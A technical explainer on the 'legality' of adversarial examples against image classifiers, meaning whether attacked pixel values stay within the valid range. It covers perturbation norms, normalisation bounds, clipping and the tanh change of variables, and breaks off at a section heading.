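# Legality of adversarial examples: whether attacked inputs stay within the data's valid range

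## What does it mean for an adversarial example to be legal?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take in a picture and output a label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made changes to photographs that were hard to see, and AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled the altered photographs as ostriches.

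An image classifier takes numbers as input, each giving the brightness of one spot in one colour. An ordinary image file can't hold a value darker than black or brighter than white, but an attack that changes these numbers can produce one. For example, subtracting a small amount from every value pushes the black pixels below the lowest value the file can hold. The classifier still computes a label from the result, and if that label is wrong, a careless experimenter counts the attack as a success.

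An adversarial example is legal if every altered value could occur in the data. In a photograph, each pixel must still lie between black and white. This condition is easy to violate in practice, partly because most models take rescaled pixel values, so black and white are no longer 0 and 255.

### The size of a perturbation

A toy picture has four greyscale pixels. An 8-bit file stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), here 0, 51, 204 and 255. Dividing by 255 gives the input x = (0, 0.2, 0.8, 1). The attack adds a perturbation δ = (−0.1, 0.2, 0, 0.2), one number per pixel, so the classifier receives x′ = (−0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2).

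Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with a norm. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the L0, L2 and L∞ norms and gives the general formula ‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Setting p = 1 gives the L1 norm.

| Norm | What it measures | Value for the toy δ |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of values changed | 3 |
| L1 | sum of the changes | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5 |
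| L2 | Euclidean length | √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.2 |

L0 can be counted in two ways for colour images, where each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once however many of its colours change. In an earlier attack, each changed colour counts separately, so changing all three colours of one pixel gives an L0 of 3 instead of 1.

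A budget (ε) is the largest perturbation an attack may use, measured by a stated norm. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its case for an L∞ budget, which limits the change to each value, on the precision of the file format. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier's output should not change when every value changes by less than that. The paper's attack, the fast gradient sign method, works out whether raising or lowering each value would increase the model's error, then moves the value by exactly ε in that direction: η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), where η is the perturbation, θ the model's parameters, y the correct label and J the training cost. The formula does not include the limits of the valid range, black and white, so it can push a value past them.

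The norms of a perturbation don't depend on whether the resulting input is legal. Reversing two signs in the toy perturbation, to give (0.1, 0.2, 0, −0.2), leaves all four norms unchanged, but the result is now (0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8), which is a valid picture. A budget limits only how far an input moves, so keeping the input within the valid range requires a separate condition.

Szegedy and colleagues included that condition from the start. They looked for the smallest r, measured in L2, such that f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ, meaning that the classifier f gives the wanted label l and all m values of the altered image lie between 0 and 1. Other definitions leave the bounds implicit. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) defines adversarial examples as the misclassified points x ∈ 𝒳 within L∞ distance ε of the original, so whether they must be legal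 depends on how one reads 𝒳, the input space. The paper later defines the set of all outputs a model can give for perturbations within ε, and this definition omits 𝒳. The omission is harmless there because the paper aims to prove that no perturbation within ε fools the model, and a proof that covers illegal inputs as well as legal ones still holds for the legal ones. In a claim of a successful attack, the same omission favours the attacker, because an illegal input could count as a success.

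### What normalisation does to the bounds

After dividing by 255, the usual image pipeline subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ, with separate figures for each colour channel. A value v between 0 and 1 becomes (v − μ)/σ. This rescaling is called normalisation, though some authors also use the word for the division by 255. Since σ is positive, the rescaling preserves the order of values, so black becomes (0 − μ)/σ, white becomes (1 − μ)/σ, and every legal value lies between them. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (Ma, 2026) attacks models that predict the direction of gold prices from chart images, and clips to exactly these bounds, replacing any value outside them with the nearest bound.

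For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the customary means are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 and the customary deviations 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. The bounds follow by arithmetic:

| Channel | μ | σ | Black | White | One grey level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.485 | 0.229 | −2.12 | 2.25 | 0.0171 |
| Green | 0.456 | 0.224 | −2.04 | 2.43 | 0.0175 |
| Blue | 0.406 | 0.225 | −1.80 | 2.64 | 0.0174 |

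The last column shows the size, after normalisation, of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. *Robust Convolutional Neural Networks under Adversarial Noise* (2015) gives the rule that one grey level becomes 1/σ, where σ is measured in grey levels (for red, 0.229 × 255 = 58.4).

The bounds differ by channel, so the same normalised value can be legal in one and illegal in another. A value of −2.0 is legal in red and green, where it decodes to about 7 and 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, but illegal in blue, where it decodes to −11. A value of 2.5 is legal only in blue, where it decodes to 247; it decodes to 270 in red and 259 in green.

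A single minimum and maximum for the whole image therefore can't be exact. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, define valid images with one such pair of constants. To admit every genuine image under the ImageNet figures, the pair would have to run from −2.12 to 2.64, but that range would also accept a red value almost 23 grey levels above the maximum of 255. The attack tools used in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) did not accept separate bounds for each channel, so the experimenters ran the attacks without them, reversed the preprocessing and then clipped the values at 0 and 255.

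A model's name also doesn't determine its bounds. The three ImageNet classifiers in Lindqvist (2021), *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples*, come from the Keras software library. The Keras InceptionV3 takes values from −1 to 1. The Keras VGG19 and ResNet50 subtract a channel mean from the 0 to 255 value without rescaling, so red runs from −123.68 to 131.32 and blue from −103.94 to 151.06. A ResNet50 whose pipeline also divides by the channel standard deviations has the bounds in the table above.

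Budgets need the same conversion. Ma fixes ε on the 0 to 1 scale and attacks the normalised input with ε/σ, which preserves the original limit. With the ImageNet standard deviations, a budget of 8/255 becomes 0.137 for red, 0.140 for green and 0.139 for blue. No single factor converts an L2 budget exactly, because the channels are scaled by different amounts, but with these deviations the discrepancy is only about 2%.

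Lindqvist ran projected gradient descent, a standard attack that takes many small steps, against InceptionV3 with an unconverted budget of ε = 8. That budget suits a scale from 0 to 255, but InceptionV3's whole range is only 2 wide, so the attack produced noise. Every noise image that fooled InceptionV3 also fooled VGG19 and ResNet50. With the budget rescaled to 8/127.5, those rates fell to 19% and 14%. The noise seems to have stayed inside the bounds, since the largest change averaged 1.99 out of a possible 2.0, so it would have passed a check of legality alone.

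Published budgets therefore mean little without their scale. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) describes its images as lying between 0 and 1 but reports an L∞ budget of 10. This budget is 10 grey levels out of 255, or 0.039 on the 0-to-1 scale.

### The definition, and the legality rate

Let lᵢ and uᵢ be the lowest and highest value that coordinate i may take, where a coordinate is one number of the input (a colour pixel has three). This is the valid range of the coordinate. An adversarial example x′ is legal if

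lᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every coordinate i.

The bounds form a box with one dimension per input value, and an example is legal if it lies inside the box. When lᵢ = 0 and uᵢ = 1 for every i, this is the "box constraint" that Carlini and Wagner write as 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1. The test gives the same result before and after normalisation, provided that the bounds are rescaled in the same way as the values.

An adversarial example is legal only if every coordinate is within its valid range, which is a stricter test for larger images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling outside its range, independently of the rest, only about 22% of such images would be legal, compared with about 99% of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Real perturbations are not independent from pixel to pixel, but the same small rate of out-of-range values still leaves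 far fewer legal examples when the images are large.

The test also does not measure how far a value lies outside the valid range, a distance called overshoot. For an 8-bit pixel with value p, *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images* (2021) uses −p if p is below 0, p − 255 if p is above 255, and zero otherwise, then averages over the pixels. The first toy example decodes to −25.5, 102, 204 and 306. The first and last values overshoot by 25.5 and 51, so the average over the four pixels is about 19 grey levels.

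The legality rate is the share of an attack's successful examples that are legal. It differs from the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack turns into errors. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images correctly, an attack turns 900 of them into errors, and 300 of those 900 altered images are legal. The attack success rate is 90%, the legality rate is 33%, and the attack has produced a legal error for 30% of the 1,000 images. The other 70% may still be vulnerable, because an attack that stayed within the valid range while it searched might have found legal errors for many of them.

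An experiment by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan shows how much this check can matter. They picked one pixel at random and replaced its normalised values with a constant p, keeping the signs. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, almost 80% of the pixels they tried changed the label when p was 100. They acknowledge that some of their settings may give images outside the original image space, and they later designed another attack that keeps all values within the bounds. The 80% figure describes the network as a mathematical function and doesn't measure how many of those changes an attacker could make to an actual photograph.

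### Where the bounds come from

For an 8-bit image, the obvious valid range is the format range, which the file format or the sensor sets at 0 to 255 for every pixel. The alternative is the observed range, which runs from the lowest to the highest value that a coordinate takes in a given dataset and can differ between coordinates.

An adversarial example can be legal by the format range but illegal by the observed range. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, white on black, and most of the pixels in each image are background. A corner pixel that is black in every training digit has a format range of 0 to 255 but an observed range of only 0, so an attack that brightens it by one grey level stays within the first range and leaves the second. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel whose gradient is not zero, and Goodfellow and colleagues ran it on MNIST with ε = 0.25,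 or about 64 grey levels. Even if all values are clipped to the format range, an example from that attack is illegal by the observed range if one such background pixel gets brighter.

Both standards are defensible. The format range tests whether the input could exist as a file, which is what matters if an attacker can submit any file. The observed range comes closer to testing whether such a value appeared in the model's training data, but genuine data can fall outside it. If n recorded values and one new value come from the same continuous source, the new one is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1, so it falls outside the observed range with probability 2/(n + 1). With a table of 1,000 rows and 50 such columns, each new, unaltered row has an expected 0.1 values out of range, and up to one such row in ten would count as illegal. A legality rate based on the observed range should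 therefore be reported with the rate for clean test data.

### Legal, valid and plausible

Few papers use the word "legal"; most use "valid", "feasible" or "box-constrained" instead. Poursaeed and colleagues keep images in the "valid range of images on which the network is trained". *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) refers to a domain of valid samples and gives a pixel outside 0 to 255 as an example of leaving it. Validity can also concern what an image shows. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) uses "invalid" for attacked images that people can no longer assign to their original class, and reports that benchmark attacks do this to 10% of CIFAR10 test images. These images can be invalid in this sense even if every pixel is in range.

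An adversarial example can meet three increasingly strict requirements. It is in range if it lies in the box of valid values, and that is all "legal" means. It is storable if it can also exist as a real file, which for an 8-bit image requires whole numbers. A pixel value of 0.3, for example, is in range but decodes to 76.5. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) separates "real" from "integer" adversarial examples because rounding can undo an attack. An example is plausible if it could realistically arise from the source of the data. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (2020) applies a similar requirement, rejecting inputs whose combination of values is too improbable for their class, even if each value is possible on its own. An image of random static saved as a file is in range and storable, but it is not plausible as a photograph of a dog.

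## Why do attacks push values outside the valid range?

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which gives how fast the model's loss (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) rises as each input value increases. The attack raises the values whose gradient is positive and lowers those whose gradient is negative. A neural network accepts any real numbers as input, so the gradient can be positive even at a pixel that is already white. Following it would make that pixel brighter than an image file can store.

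### One gradient step on four pixels

The table shows one step of the fast gradient sign method, with ε = 0.03, on a greyscale picture whose first pixel is white and whose last is black. The gradients are invented.

| Pixel | Value | Gradient | Value after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.98 | −0.6 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.03 |

Pixels 1 and 4 are now outside the valid range. They have the smallest gradients of the four, but the method uses only each gradient's sign, so they move as far as pixel 3 does. Multiplying each pixel's change by its gradient and adding the results gives an estimated rise in loss of 0.072. Pixels 1 and 4 contribute 0.009, or an eighth.

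A value leaves the valid range only if it lies within one step of a bound and moves towards that bound. Pixel 2 started within 0.03 of white but stayed legal because its gradient is negative, so the attack darkened it. If the gradient signs were independent coin tosses, an image with 20 values at exactly black or white would stay legal about one time in a million, and a typical MNIST digit, with hundreds of black pixels, would do so even less often.

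Some published attack formulas limit the size of the perturbation, ε, but don't keep pixel values within the valid range. *Torchattacks* (2020), which documents a software library of that name, gives one attack that projects each step back to within ε of the original image, but the formula as written doesn't limit pixel values to the range between black and white. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) does include this limit. It writes the attack as Π(x + ε · sign(g)), where g is the gradient and Π clamps the result to the range from 0 to 1.

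Attacks with many small steps have the same problem. The iterative attack in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* takes T steps of size ε/T, and Ma uses ten steps of ε/10. Steps of that size can't add up to more than ε, so the attack automatically stays within an L∞ budget of ε. They can still push values outside the valid range, and a white pixel leaves it on the first upward step. Unless the attack clips after each step, it computes its next gradient at an illegal input.

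The transferability paper reports accuracies between 0% and about 2% for the attacked classifiers, measured before the images were clipped. These figures may therefore include errors on images with pixel values outside the valid range.

*Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* points out that random noise, drawn without looking at the image, will also generally push some values out of range, so the problem isn't limited to gradient-based attacks.

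### How the norm changes the overshoot

An L2 attack usually moves along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε, so values with larger gradients move further. If all n gradients are equally large, each value moves by ε/√n, because n changes of that size have a Euclidean length of √(n · ε²/n) = ε. Each value therefore moves less in a larger image. If only k values change, by equal amounts, each of them moves by ε/√k.

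| L2 change of length 0.5 | Change per value | In grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over 150,528 values (224 × 224, colour) | 0.0013 | 0.3 |
| Spread over 3,072 values (32 × 32, colour) | 0.0090 | 2.3 |
| On 4 values | 0.25 | 64 |
| On 1 value | 0.5 | 128 |

Spreading the change over many pixels makes the overshoot small, but the image is still illegal. A white pixel that rises by 0.3 grey levels reaches 255.3, which is outside the valid range of 0 to 255, just as 383 is. Rounding to whole grey levels would bring the pixel back to 255, but it would also erase an evenly spread perturbation of that size from every other pixel.

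An attack that concentrates its change on a few values puts fewer of them at risk, but it moves each one further, so values much further from the limit can leave the valid range. On a scale from 0 to 1, adding 0.5 pushes any pixel brighter than mid-grey out of range, whereas adding 0.3 of a grey level does this only to pixels that are already white.

An L1 budget makes the conflict worse. The step that raises the loss fastest, as estimated from the gradient, puts the whole budget on the value with the largest gradient. *Mind the box* (2021) reports a model trained to resist L1 attacks with a budget of 12. On a scale from 0 to 1, putting all 12 on one value would move it by twelve times its range. To use the whole budget legally, an attack has to change at least 12 values, or at least 24 if they all start at mid-grey. The paper changes both the projection and the number of values altered per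 step to allow for this, and reports consistent improvements.

An L0 budget doesn't limit the size of each change. Under an L1, L2 or L∞ budget of ε, no single value can move by more than ε, so an image whose values all lie at least ε from both bounds stays within the valid range under any attack that keeps to the budget.

### Why large images are almost never legal without clipping

If each of n coordinates independently has probability p of leaving its range, the whole image stays legal with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1%:

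| Image | Coordinates | Chance of staying legal |
|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, greyscale | 784 | 46% |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 4.6% |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | about 4 in 10⁶⁶ |

The small colour image has about three out-of-range values on average, and the large one about 150.

A rate of 0.1% is low for a common attack. Suppose an image uses all 256 grey levels equally often and half of the changes are increases. A sign attack with a budget of 8/255 can push values from 0 to 7 below the valid range and values from 248 to 255 above it. These are 16 of the 256 levels, and half of the values at those levels move outwards, so p is about 3%. The chance that a 32 × 32 colour image stays legal is then below one in 10⁴². Even with a budget of a single grey level, p is 0.4%, and only about six images in a million stay legal.

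Treating pixels as independent is a simplification that can mislead badly. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, describe an enlarged version of MNIST in which a block of identical pixels replaces each original pixel. If the blocks are 2 × 2 and the attacker enlarges the perturbation in the same way, the large example is legal exactly when the small one is. The formula would instead lower the chance of a legal example from 46% to 4%, because it treats the four copies of each pixel as independent.

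Ordinary photographs fall between these cases. Pure white pixels tend to cluster, as in an overexposed sky, and some photographs have none. At the same average rate of out-of-range values, this clustering leaves more images fully legal than the formula predicts. The formula explains why fully legal images should be rare, but finding the actual rate requires counting them.

### Errors in attack code

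Normalisation also moves values outside the 0 to 1 range. In the PyTorch forum thread *Image Normalization for pretrained network*, a user who has applied the standard ImageNet mean and standard deviation asks why the values no longer lie between 0 and 1, and whether to compute these statistics for each image instead. The reply is that values outside that range are normal. Computing the statistics for each image wouldn't restore the range either, and it would give every image its own bounds.

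Two mistakes come from treating normalised values as if they were still on the 0 to 1 scale. One is clamping them to that range, and the other is applying a budget of 8/255 without converting it to normalised units. The table shows both in grey levels, using the ImageNet means and standard deviations.

| Channel | Range left by the wrong clamp | What a budget of 8/255 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 124 to 182 | 1.83 |
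| Green | 116 to 173 | 1.79 |
| Blue | 104 to 161 | 1.80 |

In normalised data, 0 is the channel mean and 1 is one standard deviation above it, so clamping to [0, 1] limits red to between 0.485 and 0.714 of full scale. A legality check won't catch this error because all of these values are legal, but a budget check will, since the clamp raises the red value of a black pixel by 124 grey levels. The clamp also reduces the picture's contrast, which may cause some of the classification errors credited to the attack.

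Leaving the budget unconverted weakens the attack instead. An experimenter who reports that a model withstands an attack at 8/255 has tested it only at about 1.8/255.

*Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a PyTorch tutorial, avoids both errors on MNIST. The code converts each normalised image back to the 0 to 1 scale, adds ε times the sign of the gradient, clamps the result to that range, and normalises again. Without the first conversion, the clamp would turn black into grey level 33 and white into 112.

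The tutorial also includes ε = 0, which is a good test of the code. The image still goes through the clamp and both conversions, so any drop in accuracy would come from the processing alone. Inkawhich reports 98.73% accuracy at ε = 0 and 32.54% at ε = 0.25.

This code still uses the gradient for the normalised image. The gradient for the original pixel values is that gradient divided by each channel's standard deviation, σ. A sign attack is unaffected, because σ is positive and dividing by it doesn't change the gradient's sign. In an L2 attack on colour images, the direction would be slightly off, because σ differs between channels.

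Copied code can lose these steps. In another forum thread, *Adversarial example generation*, a user applies a function from the PyTorch site to a ResNet50, and the posted script clamps whatever the data loader supplies to between 0 and 1. This is correct only if the loader supplies unnormalised images and the model accepts them. The posted code doesn't show whether that is the case, and the replies address only an unrelated batch-size error.

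Attack libraries leave it partly to the user to keep inputs within the valid range. Torchattacks' *Adversarial Attacks for PyTorch* shows a separate call for supplying the means and standard deviations when images are already normalised. SecML's *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet* sets bounds of 0 and 1 and applies them before normalisation, but the library also lets users run attacks without bounds.

Another error is to use the same pair of bounds for all three channels. Even the widest pair that excludes every illegal value, −1.80 to 2.25, also excludes legal red values below about 18 and legal blue values above about 233. Clipping to it would change those values even where the attack had not.

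### Where the existence theorems allow the altered input to lie

Some papers prove that adversarial examples must exist. The relevance of these proofs to real images depends on whether they keep the altered input within the valid range.

In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) let every input value range from minus to plus infinity, and they state that their analysis doesn't apply directly to images. They argue that in a network with m classes, changing about m input values (a Hamming distance, or L0 norm, of about m) should be enough to move an input from any class to any other.

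In the simplest case, flat boundaries divide the input space into regions. The attacker looks for a direction d that changes only a few coordinates and leads towards the target region's side of every boundary, then adds c · d to the original input x, increasing c until the result enters the target region. With 20 boundaries and about a million regions, changing two coordinates is typically enough if the input has more than about 250. The proof sets no upper limit on c, so the changed coordinates can end up outside the valid range.

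Keeping pixel values within the valid range can force an attacker to change more pixels. Suppose a linear classifier gives an image a score of 2.9, the label changes when the score falls below zero, and every pixel has a weight of 0.5. To change the label with one pixel, the attacker would have to lower its value by more than 5.8, but the whole range is only 1. Within the range, the attacker needs at least six pixels if they all go from white to black, or twelve if they start at mid-grey.

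For deep networks, Shamir and colleagues repeatedly change the same few coordinates until the network's output matches that of an image from the target class. L0 counts each changed coordinate once, however large the change becomes. On MNIST, they turned a 7 into any other digit by altering 11 of the 784 pixels, and found no solution with 10. They don't report whether the 11 values stayed between black and white. They list bounded values as an open question and suggest changing more pixels by smaller amounts. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect that 11 pixels are enough for a legal example.

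*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) comes closer to a result for legal adversarial examples. It covers convolutional networks, a standard design for images, with random weights and a smooth activation function. If every value in the original input lies between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 0.95 a single gradient step flips the network's decision between two classes. The step's Euclidean length stays below a constant that doesn't grow with the input.

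The proof uses three facts: the network's output is at most some constant a in size, the gradient's length is at least some constant C, and the gradient barely changes within a distance 2a/C of the input. Moving that far against the gradient lowers a positive output by at least 4a/3, which takes it below zero.

The theorem requires only the starting input to lie between −1 and 1. The altered input may be any list of real numbers, so it isn't guaranteed to be legal. However, the proof implies that the change to each value shrinks towards zero as the input grows. One of its lemmas shows that the gradient's largest entry shrinks towards zero, and the factor that multiplies the gradient stays bounded. If all the original values lie at least a fixed distance inside the bounds, the altered input is therefore legal once the input is large enough. Values that start exactly at a bound can still be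 pushed outside it. Clipping would cancel those moves, and the proof doesn't establish that the remaining moves still flip the decision.

Inputs would also have to be much larger than ordinary images to count as "large enough". Even for a single convolutional layer, the constants in the proof allow a step of length up to about 15,000, while the longest diagonal of the box from −1 to 1 is only 776 for a 224 × 224 colour image. Actual steps may be far shorter, since the constants are loose, but the proof doesn't guarantee this. The proof also applies to networks with random weights, before any training.

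Shafahi and colleagues require an adversarial example to lie in the same space as the data, which for images is the unit cube, where every value is between 0 and 1. They consider a class for which the points assigned to other classes fill at least half the cube, and every classifier has at least one such class. They then show that in many dimensions almost all of the cube lies close to those points. A typical image of the class therefore has a wrongly labelled point nearby. That point is legal because the argument only considers points inside the cube, rather than adding a perturbation that could leave it.

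For L2 changes of length ε, the probability that a random image of the class is either misclassified already or has such a neighbour is at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If the images of a class were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1, and a change of length 1 would succeed for at least 99.97% of them. Real images are far more concentrated. If a class used only the middle half of each value's range, U would be 2ⁿ. For a 32 × 32 colour image the formula would then guarantee nothing until ε passed 18, an average change of about 85 grey levels per value.

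If real images occupy a thin surface within the cube, U is infinite and the formula fails. Shafahi and colleagues suggest first thickening the surface by adding a little random noise to each pixel. That noise would push black and white pixels out of range unless it only made black pixels lighter and white pixels darker.

Shafahi and colleagues also prove a version for sparse changes that keeps the result inside the cube. When the attacker may change k of n pixels, an adversarial example exists with probability at least 1 − 2U · exp(−k²/n). For MNIST's 784 pixels, even with the most favourable value, U = 1, the bound gives no guarantee at k = 11, and a 90% guarantee takes 49 pixels. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their own method needs fewer pixels but may leave the range from 0 to 255.

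The theorem is much weaker for the L∞ budgets common in attack research. The formula is the same as for L2, but an L∞ change of 1 can turn every pixel from black to white. At a budget of 8/255, the guaranteed probability is below zero even with U = 1, so the theorem doesn't show that any legal adversarial example exists. A tighter version can help when a class fills only a small share of the cube, as at least one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes must. Shafahi and colleagues also find sets that nearly match the weak bound, so a better proof could improve the general bound very little.

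## How can an attack be kept within the range?

An experimenter can enforce the valid range after the attack has finished, enforce it at every step, or set up the search so that it never reaches an illegal input. Nearly all of these methods end with a legal example, but some weaken the attack much more than others, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

### Clipping once, at the end

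The simplest method lets the attack ignore the range and then clips its output v:

x′ᵢ = max(lᵢ, min(uᵢ, vᵢ)).

Clipping an attacked image always brings it within the valid range, but it removes part of the perturbation, and what remains may no longer fool the model. The experimenter therefore has to run the model again on the clipped image before counting the attack as a success.

Suppose a picture has three pixels with values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7, and the gradients of the loss at those pixels are 5, 4 and 3. An L2 attack with a budget of 0.5 scales the gradient to length 0.5 and adds it to the picture.

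| Pixel | Gradient | Room below white | Change | After clipping | After exact rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.354 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.392 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.294 |
| L2 length | | | 0.5 | 0.367 | 0.5 |
| Estimated rise in loss | | | 3.54 | 2.27 | 2.95 |

The first pixel reaches white after a change of 0.1, so clipping discards the rest of its change. This makes the perturbation about a quarter smaller than its stated size and reduces the estimated increase in loss by more than a third.

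How much clipping shrinks a perturbation depends on the image and the norm. Suppose every pixel is exactly black or white, which is nearly true of MNIST, and an attack adds changes of equal size with random signs. Clipping then cancels about half of them. The L1 norm halves and the L2 norm falls to about 71% of its stated value, but the L∞ norm stays the same because it measures only the largest remaining change.

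### Restoring the stated size

Multiplying the clipped perturbation by 0.5/0.367 doesn't repair it, because the first pixel would leave the range again. Earlier noise attacks found the right scale by binary search, clipping and measuring at each try. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* gives an exact solution. It looks for the factor η such that x + ηδ has a perturbation of size ε after clipping. If rᵢ is the room between xᵢ and the bound that the value is moving towards, the size after clipping obeys

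‖clip(x + ηδ) − x‖ₚᵖ = Σ min(ηᵖ|δᵢ|ᵖ, rᵢᵖ).

This sum rises in straight segments when plotted against ηᵖ, because each value stops contributing to the slope once it hits its bound. The algorithm sorts the points at which this happens, finds the segment in which the sum reaches εᵖ, and solves for η there.

In the example, p is 2 and δ is the gradient (5, 4, 3). The first pixel reaches white at η² = 0.0004, the third at 0.01 and the second at about 0.0156. Between η² = 0.0004 and η² = 0.01, the sum is 0.01 + 25η², which reaches the required 0.25 at η² = 0.0096. This gives η = 0.098, which produces the last column of the table.

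The rescaled perturbation no longer points along the gradient, but this doesn't weaken a single L2 step if the loss is linear in the input. In that case, the best legal step moves x to clip(x + ηg), where g is the gradient and η scales it, so the rescaled step is the best one available.

No solution exists if moving every changed value to its bound still falls short of ε. In that case, the published code would stop with an error.

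Rescaling also can't correct a search that followed gradients at illegal inputs, where the model can behave differently than it does on any real image.

### Clipping at every step

Clipping values to the valid range after each step keeps the input legal throughout the search. It also can't push the perturbation over its budget. The original image lies inside the range, so any value that clipping changes moves closer to its original value.

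Carlini and Wagner warn that clipping can work poorly with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next. Momentum, the common case, adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. Suppose that fraction is 0.9 and a white pixel's gradient has long been 1. The intended step has built up to 10, although clipping has kept the pixel white. If the gradient then switches to −1, the next six steps are 8, 6.2, 4.6, 3.1, 1.8 and 0.6. These are all upwards, so the pixel starts to darken only on the seventh step.

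A variant leaves the values unclipped and applies the clipping inside the objective, so the attack minimises f(clip(x + δ)) instead of f(x + δ). The function f is zero or negative exactly when the model gives the label the attacker wants. Clipping inside the objective removes the conflict with momentum but creates flat regions. Once a pixel has reached 1.3, the model receives 1 whether the pixel rises or falls slightly, so the gradient of f with respect to that pixel is zero, even though lowering the pixel to 0.8 might help.

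### Searching only inside the range

Szegedy and colleagues kept the range as a constraint, replaced the requirement that the model give label l with a penalty, and solved

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l), subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ,

for many values of c. The solver, box-constrained L-BFGS, estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients and accepts bounds on each variable directly. The paper describes a search for the smallest c that gives the wanted label. Since c multiplies the size of the perturbation, the closest example should instead come from the largest c that still works.

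The penalty method would find the nearest adversarial example if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips). A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the method finds a nearby example but not necessarily the nearest. It still found one for every sample that Szegedy and colleagues tried, so staying within the valid range was no serious obstacle to attacking the networks they tested. For 64 AlexNet examples, the root-mean-square change averaged 0.0065, or about 1.7 grey levels. On MNIST, reducing training-set accuracy to zero took between 15 and 36 grey levels, depending on the model.

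Goodfellow and colleagues note that constrained optimisation was too slow for training on adversarial examples to be practical, because every round of training had to include a full optimisation.

A faster approach keeps the box constraint but simplifies the model. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) replaces the classifier with its linear approximation around the image and solves the box-constrained problem for that approximation. The running time grows as d log d for d input values, which is little more than the time needed to read the image. The solution's quality depends on how accurate the approximation is, so the attacker still has to check it on the real model.

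The valid range can also help the defender. Hein and Andriushchenko calculate a distance within which no perturbation can change the label. They divide the correct class's lead over the other classes by the fastest that lead can change near the image. Restricting the calculation to legal images cannot raise this rate, so the guaranteed distance stays the same or grows.

### The tanh change of variables

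Carlini and Wagner remove the constraint by rewriting each pixel as

x′ᵢ = (tanh wᵢ + 1)/2

and optimising over w. The function tanh takes any real number and returns one between −1 and 1, so x′ᵢ always lies between 0 and 1 whatever the optimiser does to wᵢ. For other bounds the formula becomes lᵢ + (uᵢ − lᵢ)(tanh wᵢ + 1)/2.

The drawback is that pixels near a bound respond slowly. When w changes, x′ changes at a rate of 2x′(1 − x′), which is 0.5 at mid-grey but only 0.008 one grey level above black. An exactly black pixel would need w to be minus infinity and would never change. Carlini and Wagner scale by slightly more than ½ to avoid dividing by zero, so a value can exceed the range by a similarly tiny margin.

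They compared three of these methods on 1,000 MNIST instances, using 10,000 optimisation steps for each of 20 values of the constant that weights f against the size of the perturbation. The table shows the mean L2 size of the perturbations for their best objective. All three methods succeeded every time.

| Method | Easiest target label | Random target label | Hardest target label |
|---|---|---|---|
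| tanh change of variables | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
| Clipping at every step | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clipping inside the objective | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |

Clipping at every step did as well as tanh in this test, even though the optimiser, Adam, uses momentum. The possible failure described in the warning about momentum therefore didn't occur. Clipping inside the objective needed perturbations about a fifth larger, as one would expect if some pixels got stuck.

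The method mattered more with a weaker objective based on the model's output probabilities. Tanh succeeded on 44% of random targets, clipping inside the objective on 63%, and clipping at every step on 74%. But the two clipping methods produced far larger perturbations, with means of 9.0 and 15.1 respectively, compared with 3.2 for tanh.

### Penalising overshoot

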